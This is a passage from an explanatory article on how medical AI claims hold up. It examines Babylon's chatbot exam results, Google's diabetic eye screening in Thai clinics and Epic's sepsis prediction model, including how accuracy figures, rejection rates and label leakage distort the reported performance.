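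In the press release, "accuracy" meant the share of cases in which the right disease appeared anywhere on the list of suggestions. Six of the seven doctors beat the software's 80%, and the other, "Doctor B", scored 64.1%. The software did better on precision, the share of suggested conditions that were right. It scored 44.4%, higher than five of the doctors. Coiera calculated that without Doctor B, the doctors' averages would beat the software on every diagnostic measure, although the gap in precision is tiny (44.7% against 44.4%). Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, later answered that Doctor B was a registered doctor who saw real patients. That's fair, but Coiera's calculation shows how much one doctor can move an average of seven.

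The 98% came from weighting each case by how common its disease is. Razzaki and colleagues warn that this weighting lets a few vignettes dominate the result. Doctor A, for example, missed one very common disease, so the weighting lowered their score from 80.9% to 52.0%. The press release gave 52% as the bottom of the doctors' range and left out the warning.

For advice on where to seek care, the reference standard was the opinion of Benjamin White, an emergency physician at Harvard who had also helped write the vignettes. He set the minimum and maximum acceptable urgency for each case. Advice was "safe" if it was at least as urgent as his minimum and "appropriate" if it fell between the two. As with sensitivity and specificity, neither rate means much without the other. By White's standard, the software was not cautious enough in 3 cases and too cautious in 7. The doctors were not cautious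 enough in about 7% of their cases and too cautious in fewer than 3%.

Three of Babylon's own GPs then repeated the exercise:

| Judge | Safe: software | Safe: doctors' average | Appropriate: software | Appropriate: doctors' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 97.0% | 93.1% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| Babylon GP 1 | 90.0% | 89.2% | 74.0% | 83.5% |
| Babylon GP 2 | 81.0% | 75.3% | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| Babylon GP 3 | 90.0% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 83.6% |

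All four judges rated the software safer than the average doctor, which is the paper's best evidence for Babylon's case. But they disagreed widely about how safe it was. White, whose figure Babylon advertised, found 3 unsafe recommendations in 100, while one of the company's own doctors found 19.

White and two in-house GPs also rated the lists of possible diseases. All three gave the software a lower score than the doctors' average: 83% of its lists were at least "okay" against 90% for White, 52% against 84% for one GP and 53% against 71% for the other. Razzaki and colleagues still called the lists comparable by two of these three ratings, because the software's score fell within the range of the individual doctors. In both cases the only doctor it beat was Doctor B. (The two GPs liked its lists much better after Babylon adjusted it to make them shorter.)

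### From the score to the patient

The exam score is proof that the software can advise patients as well as a doctor only if the questions represent a GP's work, the software receives the information a real patient would give it, and a high score predicts safe advice.

The RCGP disputed that the questions represent a GP's work. In a statement carried by HTN's *Apps and algorithms may 'support but will never replace' GPs, says RCGP* (2018), its vice chair, Martin Marshall, said that revision materials do not necessarily match the range and standard of the real exam. He called it "dubious" to say that the software had done better than the average candidate. The three-part exam also tests whether doctors can make evidence-based decisions and communicate with patients. Coiera objected that Babylon had left out the cases its software could not handle, while the doctors could not skip the subjects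 they were bad at.

Babylon's medical director, Mobasher Butt, told MobiHealthNews that the college was "completely off the mark". He said that the questions had the same format as the exam and that the college had issued its criticism hours before Babylon published the paper. He also accused the college of defending a "financially self-interested status quo". The college did have a stake, since it had already accused Babylon's NHS practice, GP at Hand, of taking the easy patients and leaving the complex ones to other surgeries. But Razzaki and colleagues conceded much of Marshall's point in Babylon's own paper, writing that their result did not demonstrate an ability to pass the full exam because they had tested only history-taking and diagnosis.

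In a letter to The Lancet in November 2018, Hamish Fraser, Coiera and David Wong objected that doctors had entered the data, according to Digital Health News' *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018). A GP who is playing a patient knows which details are medically important and what to call them, whereas a frightened person with chest pain may leave out the one that matters. Babylon had chosen GPs over actors so that they would interpret the vignettes correctly. That is reasonable in a test of the software's reasoning, but it removes one of the hardest parts of the software's task. Johri replied that none of the GPs had helped develop the system, which answers the suspicion that they knew how to phrase things for it but not the objection that they were doctors.

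Written cases can also put software at a disadvantage. Imperial College London's *Study calls for improved methods of testing AI symptom checkers* explains that a written case may not contain the answer to a question that a real patient could easily have answered. So nobody knew whether Babylon's score would have been lower with real patients.

In their letter, Fraser, Coiera and Wong found no convincing evidence that the system could beat doctors "in any realistic situation", and thought it "might perform significantly worse". According to Postelnicu's *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*, they added that the study could not show how the system would do on a larger, randomly chosen set of cases. Marshall had said earlier that passing a test of knowledge is different from managing risk in a case with no clear answer. Even a co-author of the paper,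 Megan Mahoney of Stanford, said in Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* (2019) that it was "great for an internal validation study" but that she would never bring the software into a medical practice on that evidence alone.

Coiera went too far when he likened the study to testing a model on the data used to build it. Johri denied this, and according to the paper, the test vignettes were separate from those used in development. A rival company, Ada Health, later tested several symptom apps against GPs in a study co-authored by Fraser (Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues, *How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps for suggesting conditions*). Babylon was one of only three apps whose safety score came close to the GPs' 97%, according to Medical Device Network. That study also used vignettes, so it supports Babylon's safety figure but doesn't show what happens when patients describe their own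 symptoms.

### What Babylon said it had claimed

Babylon described its claim more narrowly as the criticism continued. In November 2018 Johri told Digital Health News that the company had not intended "to demonstrate or claim" that its system could outperform doctors in natural settings. A spokesperson told The Times that the chatbot had performed on par with doctors "on specific primary care cases under test conditions". A year later the company told Undark that some media outlets might have misinterpreted its claims, and that it stood by its science.

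The paper supports the narrow version of the claim, and it called for larger studies with real patients from the start. The press release, however, mentions no need for further studies, and in it Parsa said the results "clearly illustrate" how AI could relieve health systems around the world. Journalists could accurately report that Babylon was claiming to match practising doctors.

When Baker and colleagues published the study in a peer-reviewed journal in 2020, they left out the exam questions and the comparison with the 72% pass mark. They kept the vignettes and the seven doctors, added confidence intervals for the doctors' averages, and recommended real-world studies that would build to randomised trials. Babylon told Undark in 2019 that it was preparing such trials.

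### The regulators and the end of the company

Meanwhile, David Watkins, a cancer specialist who tweeted as "Dr Murphy", was posting videos of the live chatbot making apparent mistakes. When he entered the details of a 67-year-old smoker with central chest pain, the app suggested gastritis or a sickle cell crisis, MedCity News reported. In another of his examples, described by Undark, the app suggested depression or a panic attack for a 59-year-old woman who smoked and had sudden chest pain and nausea. For a man with the same details, it also listed serious heart problems and advised emergency care.

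Babylon called Watkins a "troll" and said that only 20 of his 2,400 tests had exposed genuine errors, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’*. That figure, under 1%, doesn't measure how often the chatbot made errors with patients, because Watkins picked the cases to find faults and Babylon decided which faults were genuine. His videos don't measure that either, but they did show that the chatbot could miss emergencies that a doctor would be expected to catch.

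The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), met Watkins in October 2020 and wrote to him that December: "Your concerns are all valid and ones that we share." In the letter, quoted in *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app* (Lintern, 2021), the agency also admitted that several of the issues fell outside its remit. Makers of symptom checkers had to register them with the MHRA, but there was no approval process (MedCity News, 2021). Stricter European rules would have changed that, but they did not take effect in the UK after it left the EU.

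Babylon replied that the MHRA had made no public statement about the safety of its product and had imposed no penalty. The MHRA told Watkins that confidentiality prevented it from discussing "any specific investigation", so it was investigating or had investigated something, but the public can't find out what it concluded. When someone asked for the MHRA's correspondence about Babylon, *Freedom of Information request about Babylon Health correspondence (FOI 21/248)* (2021) cited a legal bar on releasing information about a named manufacturer. The letter to Watkins was about the chatbot's safety, and the MHRA did not rule on the exam claim.

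Babylon listed on the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021 and was in serious financial difficulty by 2022. In August 2023 it closed its US operations and put much of its UK business into administration, a form of insolvency, according to NHS For Sale's *Babylon Health*. A new division of eMed bought the UK businesses, including GP at Hand, that September.

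## Google's eye screening in Thai clinics: laboratory accuracy and working conditions

Babylon had doctors enter the symptoms when it tested its chatbot, so the test didn't measure how well the software handled patients' own descriptions. The evidence for Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease had a similar gap. The software could read a clear photograph of the eye about as well as a specialist, but Thai clinics often couldn't take clear photographs. Google's own researchers discovered this by visiting the clinics, and Google published their observations.

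### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. About 30% of people with diabetes have it, according to *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, and it is a leading cause of preventable blindness. Patients often notice nothing until late, so health authorities recommend regular screening. A nurse or technician photographs the back of the eye, and a trained reader grades the picture as showing no, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. The reader also looks for macular oedema, swelling in the part of the retina that provides sharp central vision.

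Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for roughly 4.5 million patients, as MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to an eye doctor elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that most nurses felt able to spot an abnormal eye but could not tell how severe the disease was. They emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks and typically got answers one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying pictures by instant message but still usually waited days. Google's software was supposed to give a result in under ten minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic.

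### The laboratory figures

Google hired 54 specialists to examine 130,000 retinal photographs, and they produced 880,000 diagnoses, nearly seven per photograph, according to The Nation's *Hospital-business partnership aims to combat blindness in Thailand*. Google then trained a neural network on those diagnoses. In 2016 the model had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.991 on one of its test sets. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* describes the model as "on par with eyecare doctors".

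The software was then tested on Thai photographs. When Google launched the programme in Bangkok in 2018, South China Morning Post's *Google launches AI health service in Thailand* reported that the software was 95% accurate, compared with 74% for "opticians or eye doctors". A single accuracy figure does not separate missed disease from false alarms, but the gap was large, and the photographs came from the country where Google planned to use the software. IBM and Babylon had no evidence as good as this when they made their claims.

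But these tests used stored photographs whose quality people had already checked. *Replication study* (2018), an attempt by other researchers to rebuild the model, reports that ophthalmologists assessed whether each image in the 2016 study was clear enough to grade. All 25,326 images analysed in the Thai test were gradable. In a public collection from one of the sources Google had used, only an estimated 75% of the images were gradable, and the rest included pictures that were out of focus, too dark or too bright. The laboratory figures therefore measured how well the software read gradable photographs, but not how often a busy clinic would produce them.

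Verily, a sister company of Google, obtained a CE mark for the eye-screening tool in 2018. The mark allows sale in Europe, and Thailand also accepted it. MIT Technology Review noted that the rules for a CE mark or for clearance in the United States focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require that a tool improve outcomes for patients.

### Eleven clinics

Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, where they watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about the work. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Emma Beede, who studies how people use Google's health products, explains that these visits ran alongside a trial of the software's accuracy with consenting patients.

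Some nurses hoped to learn from the software's readings, and several hoped the readings would help them convince senior doctors who dismissed their opinions. "They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues.

Google had designed the software to give no result when a photograph fell below a set quality, and it rejected more than a fifth of those the nurses took. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They spent time retaking or editing rejected photographs, and were frustrated when the software rejected ones in which they could see no sign of disease. Under the study's original rules, a patient with an ungradable photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or would lose a day's pay. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of the travel, time and expense, according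 to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*.

The software also ran on remote computers, so staff had to upload each picture over the clinic's internet connection. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that staff could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours.

Refusing to read a blurred picture is defensible, since a guess could reassure someone who is going blind. The harm came mostly from the study's rules, under which a patient whose picture was refused could have to travel to a specialist. Before the software arrived, an eye doctor might have looked at the same picture, decided that it was clear enough apart from a dark corner, and emailed back that the patient was fine. That took weeks, but the patient didn't have to travel.

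During the study, Google changed the procedure for ungradable pictures without having to change the model. Eye specialists began to review these pictures together with the patient's medical records before deciding whether a referral was necessary. The software sped up screening when the photographs were good and the internet connection held. Beede described a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

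### Counting everyone who arrives

The effect of the rejected pictures depends on the denominator, the group of patients over which one calculates the success rate:

share of arriving patients who get a correct result = (1 − share rejected) × accuracy among those accepted

If the software rejects a fifth of patients and is right about 94.7% of the others, the accuracy measured in the later trial, then about 76% of arriving patients leave with a correct result (0.80 × 0.947). Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39% for the share of images rejected in Thailand. If patients were rejected at those rates, the share leaving with a correct result would range from about 87% down to 58% with the same model.

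The next table does this for 1,000 patients. It uses the trial's sensitivity (91.4%) and specificity (95.4%) for vision-threatening disease, and an assumed prevalence of 17%, roughly the rate implied by the trial's accuracy figures.

| | Vision-threatening disease | No such disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 124 | 633 | 757 |
| Wrong result | 12 | 31 | 43 |
| No result | 34 | 166 | 200 |
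| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 800 patients with a result, 155 test positive and 124 of those have the disease, a PPV of 80%. If the clinic also refers everyone without a result, as it did at first, it refers 355 people, of whom 158 (45%) have the disease. Sensitivity for the whole process rises slightly to 93%, because the clinic refers all 34 patients with the disease whose photographs were rejected. Specificity falls from 95% to 76%. Of the 197 people referred without vision-threatening disease, 166 are referred because of a rejected photograph and 31 because of a false positive. A better model could do little to prevent most of these referrals, but a lamp, a blackout curtain or a second look by a specialist might prevent many of them.

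This arithmetic is simplified, because the reported rejections were of images and most patients have two eyes. If each eye is photographed once and a fifth of images are rejected, the share of patients with at least one rejected image could range from 20%, if both of a patient's images always fail together, to 36%, if the two eyes' images fail independently.

The table is also based on the assumption that disease is equally common among accepted and rejected patients, which is probably false. Cataracts often make the retina hard to photograph, which is one reason *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* kept ungradable images in its analysis. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, a study of an American screening programme, cites a finding that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease. Some of the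 166 would therefore have benefited from the trip. Excluding unreadable images from a test also leaves out many of the patients who most need a doctor.

Human readers in the American programme also rejected pictures, calling between 3% and 27% ungradable depending on the reader, so Google's rate was high but within the human range. A study at Temple University in the United States compared AI screening in primary care centres with results from eye clinics. It showed how hard it is to get usable pictures outside an eye specialist's office, The Hospitalist reported, and found that photographers need monitoring as well as initial training.

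A developer can also change the accuracy figure by changing the image quality threshold. Software that answers only when the image is excellent will rarely be wrong, but it will reject too many images to be of much use. If a system can decline to answer, its accuracy figure means little without the rejection rate for the same patients.

### The trial with live patients

The accuracy trial ran at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues analysed data from 7,651 patients. The software gave its result immediately, and regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure. A panel of three US retina specialists supplied the reference standard.

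| For vision-threatening disease | Software | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| PPV | 79.2% | 75.6% |

Out of 100 patients with dangerous disease, the software would miss about 9 and the specialists about 15, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The trial therefore supported the claim that the software matched specialists, using live patients in ordinary clinics. Google and Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok, its partner in the programme, paid for the trial, so the evaluation was not independent. But the researchers had registered it publicly, and the comparison could easily have favoured the specialists.

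The trial excluded patients whose eyes staff could not photograph and those previously diagnosed with severe disease. The analysis left out only 289 of the 7,940 people considered, so this can't have changed the result much. Patients whom nurses had talked out of joining may not be among the 7,940. The software and the clinics referred 2,412 people, or 31.5% of those analyzed, for diabetic eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight.

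In a comment published with the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, accepted the accuracy result but called the expected benefits to care "implied but unproven". The trial had not shown that patients were more likely to go to their referral appointments after an immediate result, or that the software saved specialists' time. Nor had it settled who would check the software's readings in routine use. The trial used retina specialists, but the graders in the Thai national programme are not specialists, and accuracy might fall with them in that role. Yuan and Lee added that finding more disease helps only if the health system can treat it. (A correct result can also go to waste when clinicians ignore it, as happened with some of the advice from AI Consult, a tool tested in Kenya.)

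Some later evidence supports the first of those expected benefits. In a randomised trial of young people with diabetes described by Retinal Physician, everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye clinic in the usual way. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that patients screened with AI were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up. Neither result comes from Google's Thai programme, and patients whose pictures the software rejects don't get the benefit of an immediate answer.

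Google's record here is better than IBM's or Babylon's. Its central claim, about reading photographs, largely held up. Its 2018 publicity was incomplete, because clinics could learn little about a normal morning's work from an accuracy figure for readable pictures. But Google looked for problems while the trial was still running, changed the referral rule, and published a paper that gave journalists an embarrassing story. Michael Abramoff, who ran a company with a competing product, told MIT Technology Review that he was "so glad" Google was willing to look at how clinics actually work. IBM's Andrew Norden, by contrast, had warned colleagues that a rigorous study of Watson could be embarrassing.

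### The programme in 2025 and 2026

In October 2024 Google announced that it was licensing the model to Perceptra in Thailand and to Forus Health and AuroLab in India. The partners still needed local regulatory approvals, and they aimed to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years. Perceptra's share is about 1 million, according to The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025). That would average 100,000 screenings a year, enough for fewer than 2% of the 6 million people in Thailand with diabetes.

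*Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the model had provided more than a million screenings across India, Thailand and Australia, with results in as little as two minutes. It did not report how many of these were in Thailand, or how many ended without a usable result. Reported accuracy has remained good. In a mobile service for First Nations people in the Pilbara, a remote part of Western Australia, the software found every case that needed a referral and had a specificity near 95% (ReachMD, *Advancements in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening*, 2025).

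Thailand's plans for AI eye screening now extend beyond Google's involvement. In November 2026 the health ministry and the drug company Bayer set a target of 4 million people, according to a press release carried by the Thai news site Sanook. The ministry's medical services department has also registered a trial, *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand*, that compares screening by AI with screening by health workers. The trial could measure what the laboratory tests left out if it counts everyone who attends, including people whose photographs are unusable.

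## Epic's sepsis alerts: the vendor's figures and the hospitals' figures

In the Thai trial, a panel of specialists could decide whether a patient had eye disease by looking at a photograph. Sepsis is harder to identify because billing staff, government agencies and researchers use different rules for who has it and when it starts. The starting time is critical for a warning system, because an alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics isn't early. Epic reported good accuracy for its first sepsis model under one set of rules. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it under another set and got a much worse result.

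### Why hospitals want a warning

Sepsis affects about 1.7 million American adults a year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a page from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. About one in three people who die in a US hospital has it. Common signs include fever, a fast heartbeat and a low white blood cell count, which also occur in other conditions. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

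Hospitals used to screen for sepsis with a short checklist of vital signs and blood counts, known as the SIRS criteria. Two Epic clinicians complain in the company's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* (2021) that the checklist was too broad, since even a woman in labour can meet it. Epic wanted a model that would find more real cases with fewer alerts. Hospitals also had reason to want one, because federal agencies judge how they handle sepsis. One federal quality measure rewards early treatment, so American doctors often start treating before they are sure of the diagnosis.

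### The first model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The company had developed it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the patient, such as age, a laboratory result or a drug order, by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small, so chance patterns in the development data have less influence.

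The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. The score is supposed to be the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours, according to Karandeep Singh in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Singh, a doctor, heads the committee that oversees such tools at Michigan's hospital. Epic suggested alerting at a score between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6.

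The model spread easily because it came with the record system, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used. Epic's information sheet for customers gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Singh's hospital had licensed the model and Epic had told customers it was highly accurate, but nobody had independently validated it.

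### The Michigan test

In June 2021 Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, well below the range Epic had given. The figures below are calculated from the published numbers for an alert threshold of 6.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
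| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) lists a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12%, and the table agrees with all three. The PPV also follows from the other two and the prevalence, which was 6.6%:

PPV = (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) = 0.022 / 0.181 = 12%

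If the hospital had sent the same number of alerts to patients chosen at random, 6.6% of them would have been correct. The model's alerts were correct less than twice as often. Patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it by 14 to 1, so for half the alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the model would have needed a specificity of nearly 98%.

A PPV of 12% means staff would evaluate about 8 patients to find one with sepsis, the number Singh also gave. Healthcare Innovation and Patient Safety Solutions both say 15, which doesn't fit the PPV. If staff reassessed a patient every time the score was above the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would do 109 evaluations per case. This seems inconsistent with Singh's description of the score, which implies that a patient with a score of 6 or more should have at least a 6% chance of sepsis within six hours, or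 about one in 17. The time windows differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap, and the Michigan team did find the model poorly calibrated.

Comparing the model with the doctors may be more useful to a hospital than any of these figures. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not received timely antibiotics, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Of the 1,709 it missed, 60% got timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 680 who got neither an alert nor prompt treatment. Doctors therefore treated about two thirds of all the sepsis patients on time, and the model flagged about 21% of the rest. Some news reports gave that share as 7%, but 183 is 7% of all 2,552 sepsis patients, including those whom doctors had treated on time. It took 38 alerts to find each of the 183.

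### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the set-up hypothetical and said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first. It also said they had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, when a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. It said doctors "otherwise might have missed" the 183 patients, and that customers had "complete transparency" into the model.

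The alerts might have led doctors to treat the 183 patients sooner, but nobody knows how many of the doctors would have acted on them.

The objection about the threshold is weaker. Six was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's hospital used that threshold. A higher one would have reduced false alarms but pushed the sensitivity below 33%. It would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Tuning could not have changed the model much either, because its weights were the same for every customer, as Dutta and colleagues note. A hospital could choose when to send alerts, to whom, and for which patients. Epic did supply a "validation utility" for measuring the model on a hospital's own patients, and Michigan could have used it to get its own figures before 2021.

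Epic later complained that a study's thresholds were too high, the opposite of its earlier complaint. In that study, reported by EHRIntelligence, clinicians had first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed the higher, more accurate thresholds. Epic replied that these thresholds were several points above what most of its customers used and so would naturally produce later alerts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. Both replies are true but incomplete. A hospital using this model could have early alerts that were mostly false or more accurate ones that came late, and neither study used a setting that avoided both problems.

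### Who had sepsis, and from when

Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides had used different definitions of sepsis and its onset. He didn't accuse Epic of miscalculating.

Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it. Billing happens after the patient has left, and practices differ between hospitals and departments. Epic set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would notice, and when.

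Epic's rule gives the model no credit for detecting sepsis that doctors never recognise, although the product is meant to catch what they overlook. Suppose a patient has sepsis, but the doctors miss it and the hospital bills for pneumonia. Under Epic's rule, the patient doesn't have sepsis, so a tester would score an alert as a false alarm and the absence of one as a correct result.

The Michigan team used clinical criteria similar to those of the federal agencies. A patient counted if the record met the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's definition, or if it contained a sepsis diagnosis code together with two SIRS criteria and a sign of organ failure within six hours of one another. This is better because laboratory values don't depend on the billing department. But the definition still depends partly on doctors' judgement, because it also uses diagnosis codes. Most definitions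 that a computer can apply to records depend on doctors' judgement too. The version of the international research definition that Wong and colleagues used in 2026 requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and they concede that it leaves out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. Doctors could read the records by hand instead, but that is impractical for 200,000 patients.

Judging by a second Michigan study, the choice of starting time probably accounts for more of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures than the choice of patients does.

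### Alerts that follow the doctor's suspicion

Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model uses antibiotic orders from the electronic record as one of its inputs, and at 10:15 the patient's score rises above the alert threshold. At 11:00 a blood test shows that the kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the criteria for sepsis. A researcher who dates the onset to 11:00 counts the alert as a successful prediction made 45 minutes early, even though the doctor had already suspected an infection and ordered treatment before the alert.

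This is label leakage, which means that the model's input includes information that already reveals the answer. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured it using 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They looked for four signs of treatment: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, and a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these signs came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then evaluated the same model three times, each time using patients' highest scores up to a different point in their stay.

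| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, and a PPV of 5% is what picking patients at random would give. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) compares the tool's performance to a coin toss.

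The top row is relevant to the argument about definitions. When the researchers defined sepsis by clinical criteria instead of billing codes and included scores from after its onset, the model reached 0.87, higher than any figure Epic had advertised. It fell to 0.62 when they kept the same definition but counted only scores from before onset.

The further fall to 0.47 is due partly to leakage and partly to having less information early in a stay. The sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when treatment started and 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the comparison model lost 0.09, so by this rough measure more than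 half of Epic's drop would have happened without leakage. The rest probably reflects Epic's reliance on what doctors were doing. The simple model did as well as Epic's, or slightly better, at the one moment when a prediction could have helped.

How far the AUROC fell also depended on which order the researchers used as the cut-off. It was 0.61 before fluids, almost unchanged, but 0.53 before blood cultures. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection, so a culture order is close to a written diagnosis. A lactate order is a less certain sign, because 38% of them came from a standard bundle of tests and some of the doctors may not have had sepsis in mind yet. Lactate was the first of the four orders in 47% of cases, so the strictest cut-off may exclude a few useful warnings.

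Outsiders can't tell how much leakage raised Epic's own figure, which was between 0.76 and 0.83, because Epic shares the details of the model's development only with its customers. The effect would have been small if Epic stopped counting predictions at a doctor's first order, but it could have been large if Epic stopped at a later one.

### The first version in other hospitals

Michigan's result came from one large academic hospital with very sick patients, so it might not apply elsewhere. Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A patient on chemotherapy may have a low white blood cell count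 and a fast heartbeat without having sepsis, so on a ward full of such patients these signs don't distinguish the ones who have it. Lyons and colleagues suggested that the model may be most useful in hospitals with less sick patients, where sepsis is less common.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits from 2023 to the emergency departments of two county hospitals in Houston, where prediction should have been easier. The alert appeared when a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or more. Counting sepsis at any point in the stay, 31% of alerts were for patients who had it. But in half of those patients, sepsis had begun before the alert, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Counting only sepsis that began in the six hours after an alert, the positive predictive value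 was 7.6% and the sensitivity was 14.7%.

The number of alerts can also change while the model stays the same. After nurses complained of too many sepsis alerts, Wong, Cao and colleagues counted them before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). Alerts rose sharply, even though the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling planned operations. Like sepsis, COVID-19 can cause fever and a fast heartbeat, so it was probably setting off alerts in a model that Epic had developed before the disease existed.

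### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. The model consists of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, the international research definition, which requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function. Hospitals can also retrain the model on data from their own past patients, which changes the weights as well as the threshold. These changes address most of the critics' complaints.

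Epic told Wong and colleagues in a Microsoft Teams meeting in February 2025 that the new model's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at three health systems. Dutta and colleagues give the vendor's range as 0.84 to 0.88. The difference is too small to matter, though a buyer might prefer one published figure.

Wong and colleagues then tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using data collected after each system had switched the model on. Wong and one of the colleagues, Singh, had also worked on the 2021 study. To compare the sites, the team set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

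| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Sepsis prevalence | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

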